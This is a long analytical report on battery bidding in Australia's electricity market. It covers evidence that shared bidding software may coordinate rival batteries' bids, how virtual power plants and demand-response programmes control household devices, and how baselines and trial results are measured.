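Energy prices are harder to interpret because a battery's owner may just be saving charge for later, as at Hornsdale in 2018. On the evening of 2 July 2025, line outages and very light winds left South Australia short of supply. At 7.11 p.m. Neoen raised its price for 110 MW at its Blyth battery from $3,782 to more than $9,610 per MWh, and said it was managing the battery's charge for higher prices forecast at 10 p.m. The AER found that this rebid contributed to high prices in several intervals, some of which needed less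 than 30 MW of expensive capacity. The half hour ending at 10 p.m. was the only one between 7.30 and 11 p.m. with a price below $5,000. The forecast may have been wrong, so this doesn't prove that Neoen's reason was false.

An owner can also withdraw a battery from the market by emptying it early. RenewEconomy's *Charge, Discharge, Dominate* notes that if the price then spikes, the owner's gas plants or wind farms benefit. The article found that in the second half of 2024 batteries were involved in nearly as many high-priced intervals as any other technology, although they made up less than 3% of the NEM's capacity. It based that count on the AER's lists of significant rebids and treated frequent appearances as near-certain evidence of market power. The evidence is weaker than that, because batteries rebid constantly and some of the listed rebids had technical causes.

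### What the simulations leave out

The simulated programs learn a pricing strategy by trial and error, whereas commercial ones in the NEM, as far as suppliers have disclosed, optimise bids using price forecasts. An optimiser that treats prices as given cannot punish a rival. A program that also predicts how rivals will respond to its bids could behave more like the simulated ones, but suppliers don't publish enough detail to show whether any do this.

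The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. In the test with four generators, demand, costs and the network never changed, and no generator could run out of energy. A program bidding for a real battery can punish a rival with low prices only if the battery has enough charge, and selling that energy now means giving up the chance to sell it later.

Field evidence from other industries helps only a little. The AEMC paper cites a study of German petrol stations whose average margins rose 9% after they adopted pricing algorithms, and 29% in areas with only two stations. This suggests that pricing algorithms can keep prices high outside a simulation. However, petrol stations don't face a battery operator's problem of storing a product that may be worth fifty times as much in two hours.

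Researchers can force a simulated program to undercut the others and watch how they respond, but a regulator has only the bids that companies actually made. The AEMC staff cite research showing that a list of a program's inputs may not reveal whether it can learn to collude, and that asking companies to reset their programs as a check would be impractical. A supplier could run the forced-undercut test on a copy of its own software, with realistic inputs from the decision logs that the AER wants companies to keep, but this would still test only one program against assumed rivals. The simulations also give each owner a separate program, whereas competing batteries in the NEM often share a supplier. Eschenbaum studied that situation using real bids.

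## What happens when competing batteries use the same bidding software

Suppose two rival companies own batteries in Queensland, and both use Tesla's Autobidder. The program may choose the bids for each battery that earn its owner the most, so the batteries compete as usual but rely on the same forecasts. Or it may hold one battery back because an extra sale would lower the price the other receives. This second case wouldn't require the owners to communicate or the program to learn about rivals by trial and error. Eschenbaum tried to tell the two cases apart.

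### Two suppliers with two-thirds of the capacity

AEMO publishes every bid but doesn't record which software produced it, so Eschenbaum matched batteries to suppliers by hand, using company filings, product pages and owners' public statements. The data cover 52 batteries at five-minute intervals from April 2025 to February 2026, and Eschenbaum identified a supplier for 42 of them. Autobidder ran 14 and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10. Together these 24 batteries made up about two-thirds of the identified group's capacity (4.5 of 6.6 GW).

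| Region | Batteries identified | Suppliers | Largest supplier's share of capacity | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | Fluence, 63% | 4,620 |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | Tesla, 59% | 4,180 |
| Victoria | 12 | 5 | Tesla, 57% | 4,140 |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | AGL (in-house), 29% | 2,010 |

The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a market with a single supplier would score 10,000 and one with ten equal suppliers would score 1,000. In Queensland and Victoria, batteries are more than twice as concentrated by supplier as by owner.

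Vorrath's *Significant shift* (2026) describes a report that attributes lower prices and stronger competition to growth in batteries and more diverse ownership of wind and solar farms. In a January submission to the federal energy department, Fluence (2026) estimated that newcomers who had never bid a scheduled unit would control about 40% of large-battery capacity by the end of 2027. Newcomers without a trading desk are more likely to buy their bidding software, so more owners may not mean more independent bidders.

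Competition among suppliers could reduce the concentration. Modo Energy's *Battery energy storage autobidders in the NEM, and how to contact them* lists nine suppliers, and Currently Speaking argues that barriers to entering a software market are relatively low. But Tesla integrates Autobidder with the batteries it sells, an advantage that a new software company can't easily copy.

That link also makes the supplier map less reliable for Tesla. Eschenbaum rates half of the 14 Tesla assignments, including four of the five in Victoria, as only "probable", typically because the site has Tesla hardware and Tesla usually bundles its software with it. Eschenbaum also couldn't see whether an owner had changed supplier. Wrong assignments would probably make a real difference between suppliers look smaller rather than create a false one, but they make the market shares uncertain.

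### What changed when AEMO published batteries' charge

Until July 2025, companies had to estimate how much energy their rivals' batteries held. On 1 July AEMO began publishing batteries' stored energy with a one-day delay, along with regional totals. With this information, a bidding program could better predict how scarce stored energy would be in the evening.

Batteries seem to have traded better after the reform. Eschenbaum tried small changes to a sample of bids, such as moving some energy to a lower price band. Before the reform, at least one change to the energy bid would have earned the owner more than $100 extra in 13% of cases. After it, the share was 0.9%.

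Better measurement may explain part of that drop. Eschenbaum had to estimate each battery's charge in the earlier period from its charging and discharging, with a typical error of about 7% of capacity, whereas the later estimates start each day from AEMO's figures. The two periods also cover different seasons, with three months of autumn and early winter in one and eight months that include a summer in the other.

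Batteries with the same supplier also began to rebid at more similar times. Eschenbaum measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if two batteries always rebid in the same intervals and 0 if their timing is unrelated. Among pairs in the same region, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for those with the same supplier and stayed below 0.05 for those with different suppliers.

The evidence on the bids themselves is weaker. Eschenbaum also compared how high in the ten price bands each battery placed its energy. For pairs of batteries in the same region with the same supplier, the correlation in this placement was 0.37 both before and after the reform. The gap between these pairs and other pairs widened only because the correlation for the other pairs fell.

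Batteries can submit similar bids without coordinating. In the earlier example, a battery sold because its forecast of a price spike changed. Every battery using that forecast would have the same reason to sell at the same moment.

In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, this can still cost consumers money because prices respond more strongly to scarcity when many batteries share a forecast. Suppose customers use 80 MWh in one hour and 120 MWh in the next. At a steady $100 per MWh, they pay $20,000. If the price is $80 in the first hour and $120 in the second, they pay $20,800, although the average price is the same. In the NEM data, regions with more concentrated suppliers had more similar high-priced offers, but four regions are too few to show that concentration was the cause.

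Eschenbaum's results suggest that publishing less information, as the AEMC staff proposed, would have a drawback, because the same data that may align rivals' bids also seem to help batteries sell when energy is most valuable.

### How the conduct test works

To look for coordination, Eschenbaum searched for profits that a battery's owner could have earned but didn't. Eschenbaum first estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth at every point in the day. In the late afternoon and evening, the median estimate was $151 per MWh when both the battery and the region's fleet were low on charge, and $38 when both were well charged.

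Eschenbaum next altered one battery's bid, moving 10%, 25% or 50% of the energy offered just above the market price down to the price band where the market cleared. Eschenbaum then cleared the market again with every other bid unchanged, using Prakash's open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch program. This gave a new price and a new output for each battery, from which Eschenbaum calculated how much every owner would have gained or lost, including any change in the value of their stored energy.

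Suppose a change to battery A's bids would earn its owner $1,000 but lower the market price and cost battery B's owner $1,400. B belongs to another company but uses the same software. If the software bids for A only to maximise A's profit, it has no reason to reject the change, but if it gives both owners' profits equal weight, it should reject the change because their combined loss would be $400.

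The conduct parameter, λ, is the weight that A's bids appear to give to B's profit. It runs from 0, where B's profit doesn't count, to 1, where it counts as much as A's own. Refusing the change makes sense if

1,000 − 1,400λ ≤ 0

which requires λ to be at least 0.71. At λ = 0.5, the change would still be worth $300, so the refusal would remain partly unexplained. If B stood to lose only $600, even λ = 1 would leave $400 unexplained.

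Eschenbaum squared these unexplained amounts, averaged them over thousands of altered bids, and chose the λ that made the average smallest. The test covers 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries between 4 and 10 p.m., when batteries most often set the price. It includes only intervals in which at least two owners with the same supplier had capacity within one price band of the market price.

### What the test found

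The table shows the results for energy bids. "Improvement" is the share of the unexplained total that disappears when the test counts rivals' profits.

| Supplier's share of near-margin battery capacity | Tesla λ | Tesla improvement | Fluence λ | Fluence improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
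| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| 70–80% | 0.31 | 9.2% | 0.00 | Under 0.1% |

From 30% to 70%, which corresponds to roughly 20% to 60% of a region's installed battery capacity, λ is close to one and the improvement is clear. Below 30% the improvement almost disappears, which Eschenbaum interprets as a threshold that a supplier must pass before its customers' bids begin to protect each other. Above 70%, too few intervals have two owners with the same supplier for a reliable estimate.

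The value of λ is weaker evidence than the improvement in fit. When one battery sells more, the price usually falls and other batteries lose money, so giving their losses more weight almost always shrinks the unexplained total. That pushes the estimate of λ towards one even when the improvement is tiny, as in the 20–30% row. The improvement is modest even in the best case, where counting rivals' profits in full leaves 72% of the unexplained total.

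The threshold is also hard to explain. A program that maximised its customers' joint profit would have no obvious reason to start at a 30% share, although it would have less profit to protect when its share was small.

There was no sign of coordination in frequency reserve, but the test could hardly have found any. The 2,804 altered reserve bids had a total effect of less than $5 on other owners with the same supplier, compared with $559,000 for energy.

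### Checks against other explanations

Any battery near the margin loses money when the price falls, whoever supplies its software. Eschenbaum therefore replaced each group of same-supplier batteries with batteries from other suppliers, matched in number and capacity, and repeated the test 500 times. None of the substitute groups explained the refused profits as well as the real one. For Tesla, the real group gave an improvement of 19.6%, compared with an average of 13.2% for the substitutes, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect did not depend on the supplier. The gap was wider for Fluence, at 9.7% for the real group and 2.1% for the substitutes.

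Hindsight could also explain the effect, because a bid made in the morning may look like a mistake once the evening price is known. If so, the effect should be strongest for bids made long before dispatch. Eschenbaum found it mainly in bids made in the last 15 minutes before dispatch, and it disappeared for those made more than an hour ahead.

Ordinary caution is harder to rule out. Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026), in *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, modelled a battery too small to affect prices to investigate why batteries in California's day-ahead market had offered to sell at an average of $230 per MWh above the market price in 2024. The modelled battery bid without knowing the next day's prices and gave extra weight to bad outcomes. It held energy back even though it had no market power. More uncertainty raised its asking price when it had little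 charge, but could lower the price when it had plenty.

Eschenbaum's estimates of stored energy allow for uncertain prices but not for an owner's dislike of risk or for private contracts. Eschenbaum calculated how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain the results equally well. For Fluence, $8 to $28 per MWh would be enough, depending on its share of capacity. For Tesla, it would take $16 or $59 per MWh in two of the four ranges, and no fixed cost per MWh would explain the results in the other two.

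Eschenbaum considers most of these costs implausibly high because they exceed $11. But $11 is only how much the estimated energy values changed when the calculation used a finer or coarser numerical grid. It doesn't limit how much a battery warranty or an owner's caution might add to the costs, so the Fluence figures seem quite possible.

A hidden cost shared by all batteries wouldn't explain why the real groups did better than the substitutes, but a shared forecast might. If Autobidder's forecast is too high on some evenings, all its customers may hold back too much energy at once, while batteries with other software don't. The program may also take its other customers into account when it predicts how far the price will fall, much as the storage units in the German simulation did with each other. Both could look like concern for rivals' profits, though the second could raise prices much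 as real concern would.

These estimates come from one author and combine an inferred supplier, an estimated energy value and a recalculated price. The copy of the dispatch program matched AEMO's published price to within $1 in 72.5% of the intervals checked. The altered bids typically moved the price by only $1.28, so errors of a similar size could matter, although they should largely cancel when the same copy calculates the prices with the original and altered bids.

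### The size of the effect

Eschenbaum put the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, with $3.1 million from Tesla's batteries and $2.4 million from Fluence's. Eschenbaum calculated this by taking the altered bid that would have earned the owner the most, multiplying the resulting price cut by the region's demand, and scaling the total to a full year. The cost is roughly 3 cents per MWh when spread over all the electricity used in the NEM. The South Australian reserve product that AGL and Neoen dominated in 2025 cost more than eight times this annual total in a single quarter.

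Eschenbaum regards $5.5 million as conservative because the calculation changes one battery's bid at a time, and fully coordinated batteries would hold back more energy. The figure could also be too high, because a battery that sells more at six o'clock has less to sell at eight, and the calculation includes the lower price at six but not any rise at eight. The effect could grow as the battery fleet does if the two suppliers keep their shares.

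A supplier could have a motive to put its customers' combined revenue ahead of any one customer's. According to Eschenbaum, Tesla's standard arrangement gives it a share of the battery's revenue, so it would earn more if the combined total rose. But the sample contained 708 cases like the one with batteries A and B, where a change would help one owner but reduce the combined profit. In these cases the owner gave up about $40 on average, and other owners with the same supplier kept about $77. Those sums seem too small to be worth deliberately breaking competition law for, so the behaviour is more likely a side effect of the software's design than a plan.

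### The comparison with rental housing

Eschenbaum adapted the test from research by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim on software that sets rents for competing landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim faced the same difficulty, since landlords who share software may raise rents together simply because the software responds faster to rising demand. They concluded that the shared software also took competitors' profits into account.

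The battery result is more believable because a similar pattern appeared in the rental market, an unrelated industry. The rental study had to estimate how tenants would respond to different rents, whereas Eschenbaum could recalculate the electricity price almost directly from AEMO's published rules. It is harder to estimate what the batteries' energy would have earned later.

### What the suppliers say

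Tesla told the AER in March 2026 that its system "cannot independently deviate or coordinate with others without explicit human input". It added that the way Autobidder works removes concerns about competitors using a common supplier. Fluence told the regulator the same month that algorithmic collusion "is not occurring in the NEM today". Both statements came before Eschenbaum's study, and neither company appears to have replied to it publicly.

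Tesla's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the study. If Tesla's engineers wrote a program that took into account how one customer's sales affect another's, that would be human input, even if no battery owner had asked for it. According to Tesla's product page, Autobidder lets owners "autonomously monetize" their batteries, and an in-house team oversees its performance. The human input may therefore come from Tesla's staff rather than the battery owners.

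Fluence mainly argues that Mosaic differs from the self-taught pricing programs in academic simulations because it uses machine learning to forecast prices and an optimiser to choose bids within fixed limits. This is a good reply to the worry that programs will learn to punish each other, but a weaker one to Eschenbaum, because an optimiser can just as easily maximise the joint profit of several batteries if its formula includes them.

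Fluence also disputes the assumption that owners seldom change what the software decides. It says its customers often add their own limits during the day or write bids by hand, and that bidding on several days of very high prices in June 2025 clearly showed traders making decisions. Eschenbaum left out six days of sustained high prices, four of them in that month, so the results come from calmer days when traders may have intervened less. If traders also made most of the decisions on the calmer days, it would be hard to explain why batteries with the same supplier fit the test better than the substitutes.

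Fluence points out that the AER can already require a company to explain any bid. But the owner of battery A may know nothing about battery B, and so be unable to say whether B affected A's bid. Only the supplier has the program and the data for both. Tesla has offered to show regulators how Autobidder works. Regulators could ask Tesla to rerun a few evenings' bidding for one customer's battery without any data about Tesla's other customers, and see whether the bids change.

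## How virtual power plants and automated demand response control household devices

An aggregator can use only the capacity of home batteries, water heaters and car chargers that households don't need, whereas the owner of a large battery built for trading can let bidding software use nearly all of its capacity. The aggregator has to estimate the spare capacity across thousands of homes, and afterwards show how much they delivered compared with an ordinary day. The same is true of automated demand response, in which software, rather than the customer, turns appliances down at critical times.

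### One event from start to finish

Tesla runs a VPP in California with the utility PG&E. The owner of a Powerwall, Tesla's home battery, signs up in an app, and PG&E checks that the household isn't already in another scheme. The two companies call an event when the state's grid operator declares an alert, warning or emergency, and call further events to reach a minimum of 20 hours. Owners receive a notice, sometimes a day ahead and sometimes much closer to the event, and the battery prioritizes charging. It then discharges until the event ends or its charge falls to the backup reserve, the energy the owner has chosen to keep for a power cut.

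Owners earn $2 for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) their battery supplies beyond what it typically would. Suppose a 13.5 kWh battery starts full and its owner keeps 20% in reserve, which leaves 10.8 kWh to use. If the battery would have supplied 3 kWh to the house anyway, the owner earns $15.60 for the other 7.8 kWh. Tesla adds up the payments after the season ends on 31 October, and the utility has to validate them.

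Other schemes handle consent differently. In Texas, Tesla automatically enrols eligible customers of its electricity retail business in its virtual power plant. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) pays homes and businesses to shift their consumption. NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service Procurement Rules* (2026) require aggregators to record the date and time each customer agreed, to the second. If two aggregators list the same meter, the later agreement counts.

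American cases show why such records matter. In its *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that a company called Ketchup Caddy had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge or consent. A month later, FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) settled an investigation into whether the former chief executive of Voltus, an aggregator, had done the same. Customers who don't know they are in a scheme are unlikely to respond, so the grid operator may be counting on capacity that doesn't exist.

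An aggregator needs measurements from its devices and a forecast of what they can provide before it can sell a response. Tesla reports the available power of its Texan fleet to ERCOT every day. Household consumption makes forecasting harder. Alinta Energy, an Australian retailer, told the AER in March 2026 that a VPP can't always predict or control this load precisely enough to follow dispatch targets closely. AEMO (2021) put the forecast error for South Australian VPPs at 12–13%, compared with 2–5% for large solar farms, though the VPPs were then small and new.

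A bigger fleet is more predictable if its devices fail independently. If each of 1,000 batteries has a 90% chance of delivering 5 kW, the total will usually be within about 95 kW, or 2%, of 4,500 kW. With ten batteries, the margin is about 20%. But if the aggregator's cloud service goes down, all 1,000 may fail together. In AEMO's trial of eight VPPs, aggregators kept up to 10% more capacity ready than they had sold (AEMO, 2021).

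### Commands, prices and frequency

Under central dispatch, the aggregator receives a target and sends each device a command. It can choose which homes respond and by how much, but it needs a working connection to each one.

A utility or retailer can instead send out a price and let each device work out its own response. The Powerwalls on Tesla's Australian plan, for example, combine the household's tariff with a forecast of its needs, and charge when energy is cheap. The utility or retailer needs no data about the home, but doesn't know how large the response will be. *Transforming Demand Response using OpenADR 3.0* (Nordman, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from events on a few days a year to flexibility in every hour, and prices suit that shift too.

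Some schemes use price only to trigger central dispatch. In another Californian programme, which closed to new Tesla customers in March 2026, Tesla calls an event when the wholesale price passes $200 per megawatt-hour. Events last at most two hours, between 4 and 9 p.m., with no more than 35 each summer.

Frequency reserve has to respond faster than a message can travel through the cloud, so each device acts on its own, as Hornsdale's inverters do, and the aggregator only chooses the settings in advance. In AEMO's trial, some devices responded in proportion to the frequency error and others switched fully at a set frequency. An aggregator can make a group of switched devices respond almost proportionally by giving them different trigger frequencies, so that more of them switch as the error grows.

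A battery that sells several services may receive conflicting instructions. Some VPPs in the trial failed to deliver their reserve because high frequency required the batteries to charge while a high energy price called for them to discharge. Aggregators solved this with a fixed rule that blocks price responses whenever frequency is outside its normal band. Other failures occurred because firmware updates had changed the batteries' settings, as had happened at Hornsdale, so aggregators began checking every system's settings daily.

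### Dividing a target among devices

Let xᵢ be the kilowatts that device i contributes, by producing more or consuming less, and cᵢ its cost per kWh, including wear and any payment to the household. For an event of h hours, the program minimises

h × Σ cᵢxᵢ

within these limits:

- Σ xᵢ ≥ R, the target in kilowatts
- xᵢ cannot exceed the device's power
- h xᵢ ≤ Eᵢ − Bᵢ for a battery, where E is the energy it holds and B the backup reserve
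- xᵢ + sᵢ − uᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for a battery, where s is the home's solar output, u its consumption and L its export limit
- rooms and water stay within their temperature limits, and each car has enough charge when its driver leaves

Suppose an aggregator needs 10 kW for two hours after sunset and has four devices. The first battery holds 12 kWh and must keep 4 kWh in reserve, so it can supply 4 kW for two hours. The second is full, but its house uses 0.5 kW and may export at most 1.5 kW, so the battery can supply only 2 kW.

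| Device | Most it can give | What limits it | Cost per kWh | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charger | 7 kW | Its charging power | 2 cents | 7 kW |
| First battery | 4 kW | Backup reserve | 10 cents | 3 kW |
| Second battery | 2 kW | Export limit | 12 cents | 0 |
| Air conditioner | 1 kW | Room temperature | 30 cents | 0 |

The response costs 88 cents. If the car isn't there that evening, the other three devices can provide only 7 kW, and the aggregator misses its target however much it pays.

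Export limits can change during the day. In South Australia, the distribution company sends inverters on flexible connections a limit of up to 10 kW for each five-minute interval, 24 hours ahead, according to IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024). SA Power Networks (2025) reports that only one customer in twenty chooses a fixed limit instead. In Britain, NESO sends local networks a list of the meters in its service, and can exclude those that a network flags as conflicting with its own needs. If a network doesn't reply in time, its meters can take part.

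### Heaters and cars

Unlike batteries, which report how much energy they hold, many heat pumps and water heaters don't report a temperature. In *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information*, Kaiser, Valverde and Hug (2026) tested a way to control such devices without temperature readings in a small community in the canton of Zurich. They controlled 33 heat pumps and water heaters in 22 houses, along with up to two charging cars at a time, to flatten the load on one transformer.

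Every 15 minutes, an optimiser planned the next 24 hours and sent commands to the heaters over the power lines. It could stop a heater from running but couldn't start one, because the heater's thermostat controlled that. To protect comfort, the researchers limited how long the program could block each device, and no participant in the final survey reported an unwanted change in temperature. With a smart thermostat, an aggregator can instead raise an air conditioner's target temperature by a degree or two, so that it runs less until the room warms up.

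The driver of an electric car enters a departure time and the charge needed. Charging a 60 kWh car from 50% to 80% on an 11 kW charger with 90% efficiency takes eight quarter-hours. If the car is plugged in from 6 p.m. to 7 a.m., the program can schedule those eight within 52 quarter-hours. The Zurich program never interrupted charging below 50%, so a communication fault would be less likely to leave a driver with a nearly empty car.

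The pilot shows how much an allocation depends on predicting what a device will do. In summer, the program let most water heaters run from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. to use solar power. The heaters started immediately and had mostly finished before solar exports peaked, so the peak fell by only 4 or 5 kW. Kaiser and colleagues then changed the model to assume that a heater runs mainly at the start of each permitted period. In simulation, this raised the average reduction from 6 to 24 kW. A controller with perfect knowledge of every tank, car and household would have achieved 55 kW.

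### How messages reach the devices

Utilities use the OpenADR standard to send requests to aggregators or buildings. The OpenADR Alliance's *DER & Grid Code Management with OpenADR 3* (2025) recommends OpenADR between the utility and the aggregator, and the IEEE 2030.5 standard between the aggregator and the inverter. Australian networks use a local version of IEEE 2030.5, CSIP-AUS, which the Clean Energy Council says lets them monitor and control small devices. According to the OpenADR Alliance, the Matter standard can connect home appliances to an energy gateway, which communicates with the utility through OpenADR.

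According to the software project OpenLEADR, Dutch distribution companies plan to use OpenADR 3 to tell car-charging companies how much grid capacity is available. Charging companies commonly use another standard, OCPP, to control the chargers. Many manufacturers also have their own cloud interfaces, and the Zurich researchers used one to start and stop car charging.

These standards define the message format but leave most of the control method open. In *CityLearn v3* (2026), a simulation framework for communities that share renewable energy, a demand-response request includes the sender, direction, target power and baseline. The community's controller has to select which devices should respond.

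### Lost connections, overrides and unplugged cars

A device that loses its connection needs a safe default, which depends on what the device does. A blocked water heater, for example, has to come back on before the water gets cold. In Zurich, a module at each house checked commands against the comfort limits and replaced any that broke them. It changed 7% of heat-pump commands and 17% of water-heater commands. Some of these changes came from communication faults. Others came from a mismatch between the central and local settings for some water heaters, which left those heaters unblocked for up to 3.5 extra hours. The central system collected device records only once a day, so its plans could be based on wrong assumptions for hours.

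For a solar inverter or battery, the safe default is to export less. In South Australia, an inverter that loses contact automatically applies a lower export limit, set at 1.5 kW if nobody restores the connection within a reasonable time (South Australian Government, 2023). This protects the local wires, but an internet outage during an event could sharply cut a home's contribution, as the export limit did for the second battery in the example.

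A battery that misses a command can keep serving the house. If it received an event's start and end times in advance, it could also run the event without a connection, but a real-time command has to arrive when it is needed.

Customers' ability to override automatic control varies even among Tesla's programmes. In the PG&E programme, owners can use the app to leave an event that is under way. In Texas, owners have to contact Tesla support to suspend participation, and the battery will still sell energy when the real-time price is high enough. Another Tesla programme, in which most events are extremely short, sets every battery's reserve at 10%.

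If a driver overrides a pause and restarts a 7 kW charger, 7 kW of demand returns at once. Demand doesn't rise when a driver unplugs a paused car and leaves, but the car has less charge than it would have had. If the car could discharge to the grid, its departure is a bigger loss because its output is no longer available. *Power Reserve Capacity from Virtual Power Plants with Reliability and Cost Guarantees* (2025) models each car's availability by multiplying its power limits by one when it is plugged in and by zero when it isn't.

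### Estimating what a household would have used

A meter records only what a household used during an event, so the aggregator or grid operator has to estimate what it would have used otherwise, known as the baseline. For a working day, NESO averages the household's use at the same time on up to ten recent working days, excluding days when it took part in an event. For a weekend or holiday, it takes the four most recent such days, drops those with the highest and lowest total use, and averages the other two.

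Suppose a home used an average of 1.0 kWh between 5.30 and 6 p.m. on the last ten working days, and 0.4 kWh in the same half-hour during an event. NESO's method credits it with 0.6 kWh. If the family was out and would have used only 0.5 kWh without the event, the true response was 0.1 kWh, so the method gives too much credit. If the evening was cold and the home would have used 1.4 kWh, the true response was 1.0 kWh, so the method gives too little.

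Random errors like these mostly cancel across a fleet. If the typical error is 0.5 kWh per home, the total error for 1,000 homes is about 16 kWh, compared with a credited response of 600 kWh. Individual errors still matter for payment because, as *Semantic Technologies in Practical Demand Response* (2025) points out, participants need their own baselines to receive fair shares.

A bias in the baseline doesn't cancel out across homes. If the baseline is 0.1 kWh too high for each of 1,000 homes, the fleet gets credit for 100 kWh that nobody saved. This can happen without cheating when customers choose which events to join, because a family that is going out can easily agree to take part and would probably have used less electricity anyway.

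One remedy is to adjust the baseline using the household's consumption earlier the same day. But a customer who knows an event is coming can use more electricity beforehand to raise the baseline. NESO's current rules omit this adjustment. NESO has considered restoring it because it now buys the service closer to real time, and has also considered a correction for weather.

*CityLearn v3* uses average consumption in the hour before the event as its default baseline, which could badly overstate the response of a battery that charges to prepare for the event. Suppose a house uses 1 kW and its battery charges at 5 kW beforehand, so the house draws 6 kW from the grid. During the event, the battery discharges at 5 kW and the house exports 4 kW. The measured response is 10 kW, twice the battery's output. *CityLearn v3* limits the effect of this error by giving no credit beyond the requested amount.

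A fixed baseline is harder to manipulate but does not reflect what each household was doing. Electricity North West's *Baselining guidance* assigns 1.28 kW to a car charger and 3.68 kW to a heat pump. A charger that stops drawing 7 kW and one that was idle all evening would each get credit for 1.28 kW. That may be fair on average, unless the aggregator enrols mostly idle chargers.

The best-documented case of an inflated baseline is industrial and involves a Linde plant in Indiana that separates gases from air and can draw up to 330 MW. The grid operator calculated the plant's baseline from the previous 45 days, normally leaving out days on which it had accepted Linde's offers to cut consumption. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. It then collected payments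 for running at the lower level it had already planned. From 2020 it ran some equipment solely to use more electricity and released the resulting gases into the air.

Linde agreed to give up $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. NESO's household baseline also leaves out event days, so it could have a similar weakness. NESO prohibits deliberate inflation and requires aggregators to look for and report suspicious patterns. An optimiser could produce such a pattern without anyone intending it if its formula included the payment rule and allowed it to raise consumption on days without events.

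In March, Britain's energy regulator allowed businesses, but not households, in NESO's service to submit their own forecasts as baselines. It also cut the minimum size of a group from 1 MW to 0.1 MW (Ofgem, 2026). If each home provided 0.6 kWh per half-hour, a group would now need 84 homes instead of 834.

### Which parts are learned

The Zurich pilot used models fitted to data to forecast electricity use. A regression on two years of measurements estimated how much power the heat pumps would draw at a given outdoor temperature. The program predicted the rest of the load from the past day with the most similar weather. An optimiser turned these forecasts into commands, which fixed rules in each house could override.

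Tesla describes a similar mixture of machine learning, forecasting, optimisation and real-time control. It calls its Opticaster product the "fundamental machine learning and optimization engine" of its energy software, but doesn't say which household commands, if any, come directly from a learned model. The backup reserve, frequency response and export limits can all be implemented as written rules.

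Researchers are trying to use learned models for more tasks. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) builds on synthetic control, a statistical method that estimates a household's consumption from a weighted mix of others. NESO's baseline is still a simple average that a household could check by hand. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) simulates a VPP with a battery, cooling and car charging, in which a learned policy chooses an operating mode. The mode sets the weights in an ordinary optimiser, which schedules the devices.

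## Operating records of virtual power plants in South Australia, California, Texas and the United Kingdom

A virtual power plant's size can mean the capacity that households have enrolled, the capacity the aggregator promises for a given hour, or the power the plant delivers. In an Australian trial, virtual power plants usually delivered slightly more frequency reserve than their aggregators had promised. In California, home batteries delivered between about a third and three-fifths of the enrolled capacity. The Texan and British schemes are harder to judge, because the best-known figure for Texas is a limit on the scheme's size and the best-known figure for Britain is the total energy saved.

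### South Australia's public-housing scheme

Tesla and the electricity retailer Energy Locals planned a network of up to 50,000 South Australian homes with solar panels and Powerwall batteries. Tesla would control the batteries centrally, according to *Tesla Virtual Power Plant* by ARENA, the Australian government's renewable energy funding agency.

The scheme began with 1,100 homes. ARENA then gave Tesla $8.2 million towards another 3,000 in public housing (ARENA, *Australia's largest virtual power plant ramps up in South Australia*). Each home got 5 kW of solar panels and a 13.5 kWh battery at no cost to the tenant. In May 2023 the Premier of South Australia (2023) announced 3,000 more homes, which would cost Tesla $33 million, or about $11,000 each. This phase added community housing and offered a battery alone to homes that couldn't have solar panels.

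In July 2025 Tesla sold the whole scheme to AGL. The scheme then had 7,000 Powerwalls with a combined power of 37 MW, along with 25 MW of solar panels, according to pv magazine Australia's *AGL acquires South Australia virtual power plant from Tesla* (2025). The original plan covered about seven times as many homes. AGL said residents would keep their benefits. Without anyone having to touch the equipment, the sale put thousands of tenants' batteries under a company that already owned much of the state's large-battery capacity.

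### AEMO's trial of eight fleets

AEMO's VPP demonstrations, which ran from July 2019 to 2021, provide the best evidence of how the South Australian batteries performed. Seven participants ran eight fleets with about 7,150 customers and 31 MW of registered capacity, of which 27 MW was in South Australia. Tesla's public-housing scheme was the largest, at 16 MW.

The trial was much smaller than governments had hoped. When AEMO designed it in 2018, states were planning incentives to bring in up to 700 MW of home batteries that could join a VPP by 2022. In June 2021 the NEM had only 168 MW of home batteries, including those outside VPPs.

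Aggregators sold contingency reserve to AEMO. They chose when to respond to energy prices, because AEMO did not dispatch them in the energy market. Their share of the contingency reserve market grew from 0.6% in April 2020 to 3% a year later.

The fleets faced several real disturbances. During the Kogan Creek trip of 9 October 2019, the Hornsdale battery delivered less than half the reserve it had sold, but AEMO counts the home batteries' response as effective. On 13 January 2021, two units at the Callide coal plant in Queensland tripped, and the grid lost 826 MW. The VPPs delivered 2% to 10% more than AEMO had asked for, which AEMO doesn't penalise.

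AEMO also documented three cases of under-delivery, two of them in Tesla's fleet. The first of these two resulted from wrong settings after a firmware upgrade, which came to light when South Australia separated from the rest of the grid on 16 November 2019. The second resulted from the clash between price and frequency signals in late January 2020.

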